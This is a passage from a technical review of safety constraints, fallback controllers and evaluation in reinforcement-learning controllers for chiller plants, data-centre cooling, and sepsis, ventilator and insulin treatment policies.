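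*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) studies a learned agent that controls the chillers of an Australian university. The agent let the chillers' load fall below its lower limit more often than the rule-based baseline did. These violations were short and happened when the buildings needed little cooling. The paper still describes the agent's overall adherence to constraints as superior.

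### Networks that ignored the actions

The historical records covered less than a year, and the sequence of operations always responds to the same situation in the same way, so many settings never changed in the records. When Luo and colleagues changed an action in the input, the networks' predictions often stayed the same, because the networks relied on the state alone, which was enough for a low prediction error. Similarly, a model of the hand-worked room could fit its records while predicting that cooling has no effect.

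This fault also makes the safety filter useless. Suppose the networks predict a highest water temperature of 44.5 ± 0.1 °F for every chiller setpoint from 40 to 52 °F. With a limit of 45 °F, the filter would accept all of the setpoints, including 52 °F. If the prediction were 45.5 °F, it would reject them all. Disagreement between the networks might not reveal the fault, because all ten learned from the same records.

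Since prediction error did not reveal the problem, the team tested whether the networks responded correctly to each action. Engineers first used expert knowledge and the records to work out what should happen. For example, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons, or about 700 kW of heat, but less at 800 tons. The team then took a recorded situation, changed only the number of chillers, and compared the predicted change in power with the expected change. The early networks showed no response to the change in chillers.

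The team eventually had a few dozen such relationships and combined the results in one score:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{|\hat{\Delta}_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}\right]\right].$$

For relationship $r$ and recorded situation $d$, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change, $\Delta$ is the expected change, and $n_r$ puts the different quantities on a common scale. Suppose raising a chiller's setpoint by half a degree should save 6 kW, and $n_r$ is 10 kW. A network that ignores the setpoint scores 0.6, and one that predicts a saving of 5 kW scores 0.1. This score became the main factor in deciding whether a new model went into service. It can only test relationships that an expert knows or the records show, so it provides little information about unfamiliar combinations of settings.

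As a first remedy, the team cut the 176 available measurements to 50 and let each group of predictions use only the inputs that mattered for it. For example, a prediction of water flow might need only the flow setpoint and a few measurements near the pump. Removing inputs sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the networks responded much better to the actions.

The models still couldn't learn how the number of pumps in the second loop affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. So the team stopped training on the old controller's records and used only the data BCOOLER had produced while running the plant, even though the old controller had about ten times as many records. If those records covered a full year, BCOOLER's data would cover about five weeks.

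Luo and colleagues think this worked because the old controller changed its settings together in fixed patterns, so the networks could not separate the effects of individual settings. In Google's comparison on its server floor, exploratory data had also given better results than routine records. However, the trials were too short to run BCOOLER with and without this change, so the change's contribution to the savings is unknown.

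An operator with only a fixed batch of old records could still have run the tests and found the fault, but could not have obtained the missing data. During BCOOLER's first weeks, the protections that did not depend on its networks were the action limits, the building management system's own checks and the conventional controller in reserve.

Newer systems also learn from the building they control. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves that retrains every night on the building's data. It has a fixed safety envelope, and its training keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

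### When the limits themselves were wrong

Facility managers could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never had to write out every rule in advance as inequalities. Their first list for BCOOLER contained several kinds of mistake.

In some decisions, no candidate action satisfied every limit. The team traced this to combinations of limits that could not all hold at once. Suppose, for example, that two running chillers require two pumps, each pump must carry at least 700 gallons per minute, and a manager caps the total flow at 1,200 gallons per minute when the load is light. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the two pumps must carry at least 1,400 gallons per minute, which exceeds the cap.

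Other limits prevented BCOOLER from taking actions that the old controller took routinely. The team regularly compared the two controllers' decisions and several times found that the old one had taken an action BCOOLER would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits. They also corrected the limits on sensor readings that both controllers had been breaking.

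A relaxed limit that applies in all conditions carries the same risk as Google's fixed range on the server floor, because the old controller may have taken the action only at certain loads.

The team also found that some sensors' readings were in different units from their limits. For example, if a sensor reports water at 8.3 °C and the program compares 8.3 with an upper limit of 45 °F without converting, the reading passes even though the water is at 47 °F, which is over the limit.

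Limits that are too strict are easier to find than limits that are missing, because they leave the program without an action or make it differ visibly from the old controller. A missing limit causes no error message, so somebody has to notice an odd decision and recognise that it is dangerous, possibly after the equipment has carried it out. The problems that Luo and colleagues describe with conflicting and relaxed limits all involve excessive strictness, so they don't show that the final list was complete.

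### Handing control back

The conventional controller ran each plant by default, and the plant accepted BCOOLER's recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Trane and the BCOOLER team could also each switch BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

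The trigger for a broken limit acts only after a violation has begun, so it can shorten the violation but can't prevent it. It may also act too late for a slow system. In the hand-worked room example with a rate limit, a fallback controller might take over at 27 °C, at peak load and after a cooling command of 0.3. The room would then reach 28.6 °C even if the controller increased cooling as fast as the rate limit allows.

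The trigger for an empty list acts earlier, because the filter may reject every candidate before any reading has broken a limit. But if the networks' predictions are correct and every permitted action leads to a violation, the conventional controller can't avoid one either, unless it has actions that BCOOLER lacked. Handing over is still useful because the plant's operators know and trust that controller, but it doesn't guarantee that the plant will stay within its limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building control, describes a power-grid example in which small violations remained after a layer corrected the learned controller's commands, and a hard guarantee would have required a fallback.

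BCOOLER's later networks did not train on what the conventional controller did after it took over, so these handovers may also have left the kind of gap in the training data that Xue and colleagues describe.

### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

Each chiller used a sensor in the water leaving it to reach its setpoint. The limit of 45 °F applied to a different sensor, in the main supply pipe. The two sensors should have read nearly the same, but in one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher, so with a setpoint of 45 °F the supply sensor read only 43 °F.

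BCOOLER learned this difference from the data. When it wanted the warmest permitted water, which takes less energy to produce, it chose a setpoint of 47 °F, and the supply sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as one of the improvements that BCOOLER found. The table shows why the difference between the sensors matters for safety:

| Chiller sensor compared with supply sensor | Supply reading at a setpoint of 45 °F | Supply reading at a setpoint of 47 °F |
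|---|---|---|
| 2 °F higher | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Equal | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| 2 °F lower | 47 °F | 49 °F |

A fixed ceiling of 45 °F on the setpoint would have wasted energy in this plant. In a plant with the opposite error, the same ceiling would have let the supply water exceed its limit by two degrees. Limiting the supply reading directly avoids both problems, as long as the supply sensor is accurate. If that sensor was the faulty one, the water was at 47 °F when BCOOLER was recorded as meeting its limit.

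The difference can also change suddenly. Sensors drift over time, and Luo and colleagues show a jump in the chillers' readings after a technician recalibrated them. If the two sensors then agree, a 47 °F setpoint produces a 47 °F supply reading. BCOOLER retrained every day, but on all the data collected so far. After 30 days with a difference of 2 °F and one day with none, a network that averaged its data would still predict a difference of about 1.9 °F. Until its predictions adjusted, the plant would have to rely on the fallback controller, which takes over only if the excess is larger than the tolerated amount.

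The team found some sensors in its data that gave physically impossible readings and others that were stuck at one value. A stuck sensor is harder to detect. A check on the sensor's normal range catches an impossible reading, but a supply sensor stuck at 44 °F passes that check and satisfies the 45 °F limit no matter how warm the water gets.

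## A production data centre run by a policy learned only from its records

BCOOLER's team eventually stopped training on the old controller's records and used only data that BCOOLER had produced. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started without any data from their own policy. They trained it on the logs of a commercial data centre in China, without a simulator, and then let it control the air-cooling units of two server rooms.

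The rooms host a large video-sharing site. Room A has 11 cooling units and Room B has ten, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve, so controlling all of Room A takes 22 commands every five minutes. The logs cover 20 months in Room A and 15 months in Room B, or about 320,000 records in total, but they contain only a narrow range of control actions. PID loops ran the units throughout, staff rarely changed the temperature setpoints, and some fans held almost the same speed for long periods.

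In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues studied how the quality of a batch of data affects learning by adding random noise to a controller's actions in simulated buildings. They found that offline learners needed some of the resulting poor decisions in their data to learn a good policy.

### A thermal model with a map of the room

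Zhan and colleagues try to compensate for the limited data with knowledge of the room and of physics. Their thermal model is a graph in which each cooling unit and sensor is a node. Each sensor is linked to neighbouring sensors and to nearby cooling units. The network passes information only along these links, so it is less likely to represent a coincidence between distant parts of the room as a direct effect.

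The model compresses the state and the action into two short lists of numbers, $z_s$ and $z_a$. A forward network $f$ predicts how $z_s$ will change in the next step. A reverse network $g$ starts from the next state and predicts the change back. Training penalises any mismatch between them:

$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \big\lVert f(z_s,z_a) + g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

This is the time-reversal symmetry in the method, the idea that one law should describe a process run forwards or backwards. Mixed warm and cold air doesn't separate again by itself, but the penalty requires only that the two predicted changes cancel. Suppose the forward network predicts that a room will warm from 24.0 to 24.5 °C, while the reverse network predicts that a room at 24.5 °C came from 24.2 °C. The changes sum to $0.5-0.3=0.2$, and the penalty is the square of that, 0.04.

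The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value and $a$ is the recorded action. The second term keeps the policy near the records, to limit extrapolation error. The third discourages actions for which the forward and reverse predictions disagree. With a narrow batch, the symmetry term is meant to let the policy move further from the records without trusting implausible predictions. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the estimated value counts against both restraints.

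However, the symmetry can't reveal an effect that is missing from the log. Three different models fitted the hand-worked room's log when cooling was always at 0.5. Each predicts a forward change of $d-ba$, where $b$ is the effect of cooling and $a$ is the cooling setting, and a reverse change of $-(d-ba)$. These cancel for every $b$ and $a$, so all three models have a symmetry penalty of zero. The penalty can help reject a model whose forward and reverse predictions conflict, but it can't identify which of the consistent models is true.

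The graph and the symmetry both reduced the error in predicting Room B's historical data several steps ahead. On a small test bed, removing the symmetry made the policy clearly less efficient. Neither result shows whether the model correctly predicts the effects of unfamiliar commands. The early networks for BCOOLER had predicted well even though they ignored the actions.

### Temperature limits as smooth penalties

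The air in the cold aisles should stay at or below 25 °C. This limit enters the training only through the reward:

$$r = r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-25}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big).$$

Here $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $T_n$ is the reading of cold-aisle sensor $n$, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, with its own threshold $\rho_L$. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed.

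With temperatures in °C, a sensor adds 0.13 to the sum at 23 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C, 1.31 at 26 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, so this is a soft constraint that the policy can trade against energy use. The sum also hides hot spots, because a room with one sensor over the limit can get a smaller penalty than a room with none. Nine sensors at 23 °C and one at 27 °C add up to about 3.3, while ten at 24.5 °C add up to about 4.7.

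The reward's protection also depends on its weights, which Zhan and colleagues set so that each term averages 1 over the records. Suppose a room has 40 cold-aisle sensors that all read 23 °C in the log. Warming the whole room to 25 °C would then lower the reward by about 4.5, far more than stopping the fans could raise it. But letting a single sensor rise to 27 °C would lower it by only 0.39, while slowing every fan by 20% would raise it by 0.49. The reward in this example protects the average temperature well but individual racks poorly. Multiplying the temperature weight by five would make the penalty for the single warm sensor larger than the gain from slowing the fans.

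On the test bed, the team tried the original weight and weights five and ten times as large. None of the policies broke the limit in six-hour runs at low and high load, and all used similar amounts of energy. These results are reassuring about the choice of weight, but the test bed had only one cooling unit and its policy could not trade one fan against another. The team acknowledges that penalties may not ensure safety in special conditions and suggests adding explicit constraints in future work.

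### The ranges and checks around the policy

In operation, the policy had fewer fixed limits than the controllers on Google's server floor or in BCOOLER's buildings. The paper describes these measures:

- The program scales fan speeds and valve openings to between 0% and 100%, the full range of the equipment. The paper mentions no narrower range based on past operation.
- Each command is the average of the policy's last five outputs.
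- The program filters out faulty sensor data.
- Before deployment, the team chose among models by off-policy evaluation and by inspecting their outputs without letting them act.
- The operator at first allowed the policy to control only four units per room, later six, and finally all of them. PID loops ran the rest.

The averaging works as a rate limit. Each new output replaces one of five values between 0% and 100%, so a command can change by at most 20 percentage points per step. But the averaging also delays the response to an emergency. If the policy's output jumps from a steady 40% to 90% and stays there, the unit receives 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and then 90%, and takes 20 minutes to reach 90%.

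The paper describes no fallback controller, no automatic override and no filter that checks the predicted temperature before a command goes out. The program sends its commands directly to the cooling units. The data centre probably had alarms and staff who could restore the PID loops, but the paper doesn't describe what would have triggered a handover. When the policy ran only some of the units, the PID loops on the others could respond to warmer air and partly compensate for a mistake.

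### The energy saved

Zhan and colleagues measure efficiency as the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers:

| Units under the policy | Length of runs in each room | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 hours over two days | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Four | 21.5 hours over three days | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Six | Six days | 3.63% | 5.06% |
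| All | 24 hours in A, 55 hours in B | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The reported savings of 14% to 21% cover only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers that make the cold water, and amount to roughly 1% of the servers' electricity. The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the valves slightly more, which could shift work to the chillers. In a before-and-after test in each room, the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water hardly changed, but the paper gives no figure for the chillers' electricity.

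The PID runs in the table took place in May and the runs with all units in October and November, so conditions differed. In a longer comparison, the policy controlled four units in Room B for two weeks in June, then the PID loops controlled them again for two weeks in July. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Alternating the controllers daily, as BCOOLER's team did, would have separated their effects from those of the weather more reliably.

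Over more than 2,000 hours of experiments in 2024, the team observed no violation of the temperature limit. In the two-week runs, the PID loops also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. In a separate comparison lasting 48 hours per controller, the aisles were slightly cooler under the policy, so the savings did not depend on running the rooms closer to their limit. However, the experiments provide little evidence of how the policy would behave near the limit, because it stayed well away from it.

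### Rival methods on a test bed

The operator would not have allowed riskier methods into the server rooms, so the team compared them on a test bed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. The policy controlled a single temperature setpoint, which it updated every two minutes. The team lowered the limit to 22 °C to make the task harder.

The methods tested for comparison included the unit's own PID controller, Google's predictive controller from 2018, FISOR and three other learning methods. Each ran for six hours at each of three loads. Two of the learning methods, CCA and CQL, saved energy but did poorly at staying within the temperature limit. The new method had no violations and the highest efficiency at every load.

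This is weaker evidence about narrow batches because the team had deliberately varied the loads and control settings on the test bed for 61 days. Zhan and colleagues point out that such variation makes learning easier for existing methods. Nobody tested those methods on the production rooms, so the comparison can't show which one works best with records from routine operation.

### How much 2,000 clean hours can show

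Suppose violations occur independently at a constant rate of $\nu$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is $e^{-2000\nu}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trial leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$\nu = \frac{\ln 20}{2000} \approx \frac{3}{2000},$$

or about one violation per 667 hours. That is 13 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't establish it. To show in this way that a policy breaks the limit at most once a year, an operator would need about three years without a violation.

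The same calculation gives weaker results for parts of the trial. The long runs with every unit under the policy total 79 hours, which alone are consistent with a rate as high as one violation per 26 hours. The 18 hours without a violation on the test bed are consistent with a rate as high as one per six hours. The engineers had other reasons to expect a lower rate, such as the temperatures they saw and the policy's closeness to past behaviour.

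A constant rate is also a generous assumption. Violations are likely to cluster during heat waves or after equipment failures, and hours without a violation in ordinary conditions do not show how the policy handles either. If a cooling unit in the room fails on average once every two years, the chance of no failure during a 2,000-hour trial is about 89%. A policy that overheated the room after every such failure, and never otherwise, would therefore have about an 89% chance of completing the trial without a violation.

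The evidence also becomes outdated, because the software is designed to let engineers retrain the policy on new records every few months. Each retrained policy is a new controller, and only if it behaves like the previous one are the previous policy's hours without incident evidence that it is safe.

### Testing in stages

An operator can't wait for dangerous conditions to occur by chance. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-stage sequence of tests for learned controllers of liquid-cooled data centres. Its benchmark is built on a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, and the paper reports results only from that simulator.

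| Proposed stage | Problems it can reveal | Closest step in the Chinese data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator, with added safety rules | Violations during failures and extreme loads, if the simulator models them correctly | None |
| Tests on a small physical system | Delays, sensor noise and errors in the simulator | The test bed, which had a different type of cooling unit |
| Shadow mode, in which the program logs the policy's commands without carrying them out | Implausible commands and faulty data connections | Inspection of the models' outputs |
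| Supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant | The real effects of the policy's commands | Control of four units, then six, then all |

The simulator can reveal large differences between policies before any hardware is at risk. A controller that ran only the cooling towers kept server temperatures between 20 and 40 °C for 79% of the time with one learning algorithm and 45% with another. The best design reached 96%, compared with 77% for a rule-based controller. It was still outside the range 4% of the time, so it would need the safety rules that Naug and colleagues plan to add.

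Shadow mode carries no physical risk, but it can't test a temperature limit because the old controller still runs the cooling. If the policy proposes slower fans, the log records the lower speed but not the warmer air that would have followed. The first evidence about temperatures under the policy comes when it takes control of part of the plant, and even then the parts still under conventional control may hide some of its mistakes.

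### Correcting commands with a physical model

A filter can also check each command from a policy trained on penalties before the command takes effect. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes a system called Safari that uses such a filter. Safari first learns offline to copy a safe conventional controller from its logs. It then continues learning in operation, while the filter makes the smallest change to each proposed action that keeps the predicted temperature within a limit of 32 °C.

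This is the projection used in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, but with a physical model instead of a learned linear one. In its simplest form, the model is

$$T_{\text{zone}} = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{P}{k f},$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature of the supplied air, $P$ is the server power, $f$ is the airflow and $k$ is a constant fitted to the logs. Suppose the log shows that 100 kW of servers warm an airflow of 10 kg/s by 10 °C, so $k=1$. If the policy proposes supplying air at 15 °C and only 5 kg/s, the model predicts 35 °C. Raising the flow to 5.9 kg/s would be enough to meet the limit, though the filter may change the flow and the supply temperature together.

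The prediction works for an airflow missing from the log because we know from physics how power and airflow combine, and the plant measures both. Only one constant is unknown, compared with two in the hand-worked room, so records at a single setting can determine it.

In tests, a general-purpose neural network predicted temperatures to within 0.5 °C on average only if its training data included random commands and unsafe temperatures. A version of the physical model that follows the temperature within each 15-minute control period had an average error below 0.9 °C using only safe records.

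Wang and colleagues tested Safari only in simulation. With server loads from a real data centre, the results during learning were:

| Controller | Average total power (kW) | Violations | Median excess (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 | – | – |
| Learned, with penalties only | 79.5 | 3,446 | 4.46 |
| Safari, assuming a constant load in each period | 81.3 | 42 | 0.65 |
| Safari, assuming the fastest load increase on record | 82.2 | 18 | 0.34 |

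The filter removed about 99% of the violations for roughly 3% more power. The 3,446 violations can't be used to predict how many the policy in the Chinese data centre would commit, because the learner in this test explored on the running plant, whereas Zhan and colleagues finished training before deployment. Their rooms record server power, so an engineer could fit a similar model there and use it to filter the policy's commands.

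The simplest model assumes evenly mixed air, so it would miss a single hot rack. For uneven rooms, Wang and colleagues derived a faster model from a detailed airflow simulation. In a month of simulated training, the better version of this model almost always kept the temperature difference between hot and cold aisles within the 20 °C limit.

Some violations remained in nearly every test. The fastest load increase came from four days of records, and a future load could rise faster. Wang and colleagues think it is difficult to guarantee that no violations will occur, because temperatures are partly random, so they suggest a final safeguard outside the learned controller. Data centres usually have spare cooling units in case one fails. An operator could build a duct from a spare unit to the hot zone, check the temperature every second, and switch the unit on just before the temperature reaches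 the limit. Unlike a fallback program that uses the same fans and valves, this would add cooling capacity. The team expects the unit to run so rarely that its energy use would be negligible, but did not test the idea.

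## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Because a half-trained policy could harm patients, most researchers develop treatment policies from past patients' records. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose a method for doing this, OGSRL, and test it on sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, the policy chooses an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

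### A guardian for states and treatments

A policy can bring patients into states that the records don't cover, even if each of its treatments is common. A litre of fluid in four hours may be an ordinary dose, but a policy that repeats it for three days gives the patient 18 litres, and the records may contain no such patient. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common method for medical data, lowers the estimated value of treatments that the records lack, but Yan and colleagues point out that it does nothing about unfamiliar patient states.

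OGSRL adds a guardian, a classifier that checks the state and the treatment together. In theory, the guardian is the smallest region that leaves out at most a chosen share $\alpha_c$ of the recorded state-treatment pairs. A polynomial describes the region's boundary, which is an ellipse in the simplest case. In the experiments, the guardian instead estimates how densely the recorded pairs lie around a new pair, and rejects the new pair if the density is too low. If the designer sets the threshold to exclude 5% of the recorded pairs, the guardian rejects one in twenty of the treatments that clinicians actually gave, because the patient or the dose was unusual.

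The learner fits a model of how patients respond to treatment. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in that model, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le l_g \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le l_j.$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a pair outside the guardian's region and 0 for a pair inside it, so the first constraint limits the expected number of unfamiliar steps. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 would mean that at most 5% of simulated patients ever leave the region.

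The costs $c_j$ cover two medical risks: blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour. These costs are necessary because clinicians' records can include dangerous treatments. But both constraints are soft and apply to an average over patients, so a few patients could still have low oxygen for many hours.

### What the theorem guarantees

The first guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$, the policy stays for $H$ steps within the states and treatments that the records support. Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guardian's region extends beyond what the records support, and $\beta$ is the chance that a patient's course leaves the region. By the main theorem, with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$, the average safety costs also stay within their limits for real patients and the reward is close to the best possible.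 If $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, these lower bounds are 90% and 70%.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Every supported pair of state and treatment occurs with at least some minimum density. Yan and colleagues call this a strong assumption in general.
- The probability densities behind the data change smoothly.
- The polynomial is flexible enough, and the designer has chosen the share $\alpha_c$ well.
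- The learner tightens the safety limits enough to allow for errors in its model.
- The patient's next state depends only on the recorded state and the treatment.

The theorem on the guardian and its proof also have mathematical problems. The theorem bounds $\delta$ by $e^{-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded pairs and $\alpha$ is the share that an ideal region would leave out, but the proof arrives at $e^{-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2}$. For a gap of 0.01 between the two shares and a $\delta$ of 5%, the first formula requires 13 pairs and the second about 15,000. The proof also treats the pairs as independent, although consecutive records of one patient are closely related. Finally, it concludes that the learned region lies inside the ideal one because its volume is no larger, but a smaller region can lie partly outside a larger one.

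The allowance for model errors can also be too large to be useful, because it includes a term for everything that happens after step $H$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $H=20$, this term is about 8,000 times the largest cost of a single step, while the total discounted cost can never exceed 100 times that cost. No policy could meet a limit tightened that far. A smaller discount factor would shrink the term, but the argument that links the guardian's constraint to a probability holds only when the discount factor is close to 1.

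### Simulated results for sepsis

Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The state has 13 variables, including oxygen saturation, urine output, level of consciousness and age. The reward is higher when the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, is lower.

They compared policies with and without the guardian. CQL and a variant of it learn directly from the records. Two other methods are trained on the fitted patient model, one without the safety costs and one with them. The full OGSRL method combines the safety costs with the guardian. Agreement in the table is the share of decisions in which the policy's doses were close to the clinicians'.

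| Method | Guardian | Agreement | Estimated mortality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | – | 6.32% | 73.5 |
| CQL | No | 79% | 4.86% | 93.3 |
| CQL | Yes | 91% | 5.53% | 110.3 |
| CQL variant | No | 83% | 4.81% | 87.6 |
| CQL variant | Yes | 83% | 5.17% | 108.4 |
| Patient model, no safety costs | No | About 0% | – | 7.4 |
| Patient model, no safety costs | Yes | 57% | 2.32% | 112.3 |
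| Patient model with safety costs | No | About 0% | – | 7.7 |
| Patient model with safety costs | Yes | 55% | 1.38% | 111.0 |

The guardian changed the results most for the methods that use the patient model. Without it, their policies moved far from the records and earned almost no reward. With CQL and its variant, the guardian raised both the reward and the estimated mortality, so a higher reward doesn't always mean lower estimated mortality.

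The reported 78% reduction in mortality, from 6.32% to 1.38%, happened only in simulation. Starting from a real patient's state, the program applied the policy's treatment and predicted the next state from similar historical cases, repeating this until the simulated patient died or the run ended. The patient model used for training relied on the same nearest-neighbour approach, so a policy that looked good because of an error in that model would probably look good in the evaluation too.

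### Fixed ranges for ventilators and insulin

A ventilator has several settings, each with its own range. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, trained policies that choose six of them every hour, using records of 12,572 patients from hospitals in Europe and the United States. One setting is a choice between two modes, and the others are continuous:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Control mode | By volume or by pressure |
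| Breathing rate | 5 to 60 per minute |
| Volume of each breath | 3 to 12 ml/kg |
| Driving pressure, which pushes each breath in | 0 to 26 cmH₂O |
| PEEP, the pressure left in the lungs after each breath | 0 to 20 cmH₂O |
| Oxygen in the supplied air | 21% to 100% |

The paper does not say who chose these limits. Clinicians defined intervals for a version of the policy that picks actions from a list, but the top intervals extend to 40 cmH₂O for driving pressure and 50 cmH₂O for PEEP, so a program that checked commands against the intervals would allow pressures above the limits.

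A separate range for each setting does not rule out dangerous combinations, as with the fans on Google's server floor. Yousuf and colleagues note that a low breath volume together with a low oxygen setting could cause severe hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. Their list-based policy therefore uses only the 1,870 combinations that occur in the records, out of 26,880 possible. This helps, but a combination that clinicians used for one patient remains available for every other patient. The study reports no patient outcomes for settings near the ends of the ranges.

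An earlier policy, from *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022), recommended settings within ranges that clinical trials had found safe. Staying within those ranges does not show that each setting suited the patient. If one patient needs a breath volume of 6 ml/kg and another needs 8, a policy that swaps the two stays within the range and matches the clinicians' overall distribution of settings. Yousuf and colleagues found that their policies' breath volumes had a similar distribution to the clinicians', but differed much more when the researchers accounted for each patient's state.

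A fixed dose range may guarantee little safety, as simulated insulin dosing shows. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. They limited every policy network to 0 to 0.5 units of insulin per minute. The upper limit is 30 units an hour, but many adults with type 1 diabetes need only a few dozen units a day.

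A run ended early if blood glucose fell below 10 mg/dl or rose above 600, both of which are life-threatening. Almost every run ended this way under some policies that imitated the recorded doses, but this happened much less often under other policies with the same dose range. The lower end of the dose range also offers limited protection, because a controller that has given too much insulin can stop adding more but cannot remove what is already in the body, which can act for hours.

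The allowed range of insulin doses is the same for every patient, but the safe dose depends on the patient's glucose, weight, meals and insulin sensitivity. A dose that an adult with high glucose needs could kill a child whose glucose is already low.

### When sicker patients receive more of a drug

A learner can adapt the dose only to what the records contain. Suppose 1,000 sepsis patients have identical records, but half have very low blood pressure, which the records omit. Clinicians can see the low pressure at the bedside and give most of those 500 patients a larger dose of vasopressor.

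| Blood pressure | Dose | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly low | Smaller | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Slightly low | Larger | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Very low | Smaller | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Very low | Larger | 450 | 180 | 40% |
| Not recorded | Smaller | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| Not recorded | Larger | 500 | 183 | 36.6% |

In both groups, the larger dose saves lives. The learner has only the last two rows, where the larger dose appears to more than double the death rate. It would therefore choose the smaller dose for everyone and predict that 14% of patients would die. In fact, 30% would die, compared with 25.3% under the clinicians and 23% if everyone received the larger dose.

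Statisticians call this confounding, because the severity of the illness affects both the dose and the outcome. Both doses are within any reasonable range and each has 500 records, so a guardian would accept both. Recording blood pressure would let the learner compare the doses within each group, but more records of the same kind would not help.

The 13 variables that Yan and colleagues use do not include blood pressure, although their policy doses a drug given to raise it. Other variables, such as urine output, carry some of the same information, so the bias may be smaller than in this example. Their theorem assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects the patient's response, so it does not cover this bias.

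### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what clinicians did to estimate how well a policy would work, before anyone uses it on patients. The simplest method averages the outcomes of patients who received the treatment the policy would have chosen.

Estimates of a new policy's results from hospital records become more uncertain as the policy departs from practice more often, because fewer recorded stays match it. Suppose clinicians choose between two doses by tossing a coin, and the new policy always gives the larger one. If each stay involves a single decision, about half of 18,923 recorded stays match the policy. If each involves 18 decisions, only one stay in 262,144 would match on all of them, so the expected number of matching stays is 0.07. A policy that changes only one of the 18 decisions and leaves the rest to the coin would still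 match about half the stays.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a method from the work of Le and colleagues on batch learning under constraints, doesn't need exact matches. It trains a value function towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the treatment that the new policy would give next. If clinicians never gave that treatment to a similar patient, the target is subject to extrapolation error. Yousuf and colleagues used this method for their ventilator policies, and measured separately how closely each policy's choices resembled the records:

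| Policy | Estimated value | Similarity to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| IQL, which avoids estimating unseen actions | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC, which penalises disagreement between networks | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Higher numbers are better in both columns. The policies that differed most from the records had the highest estimated values. The estimates alone are not enough to tell whether these policies are better or the method overestimated their values. When the team converted intervals back to exact settings in ways that differed more from the records, the method greatly overestimated the values or failed to converge.

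In a simulator, researchers can check an estimate of a policy's performance by running the policy. Frost and colleagues did this for insulin and found that fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate for CQL and IQL when they kept the original timing of decisions. When they averaged the records over two or four hours, as many medical studies do, fitted Q-evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician whose records it had learned from.

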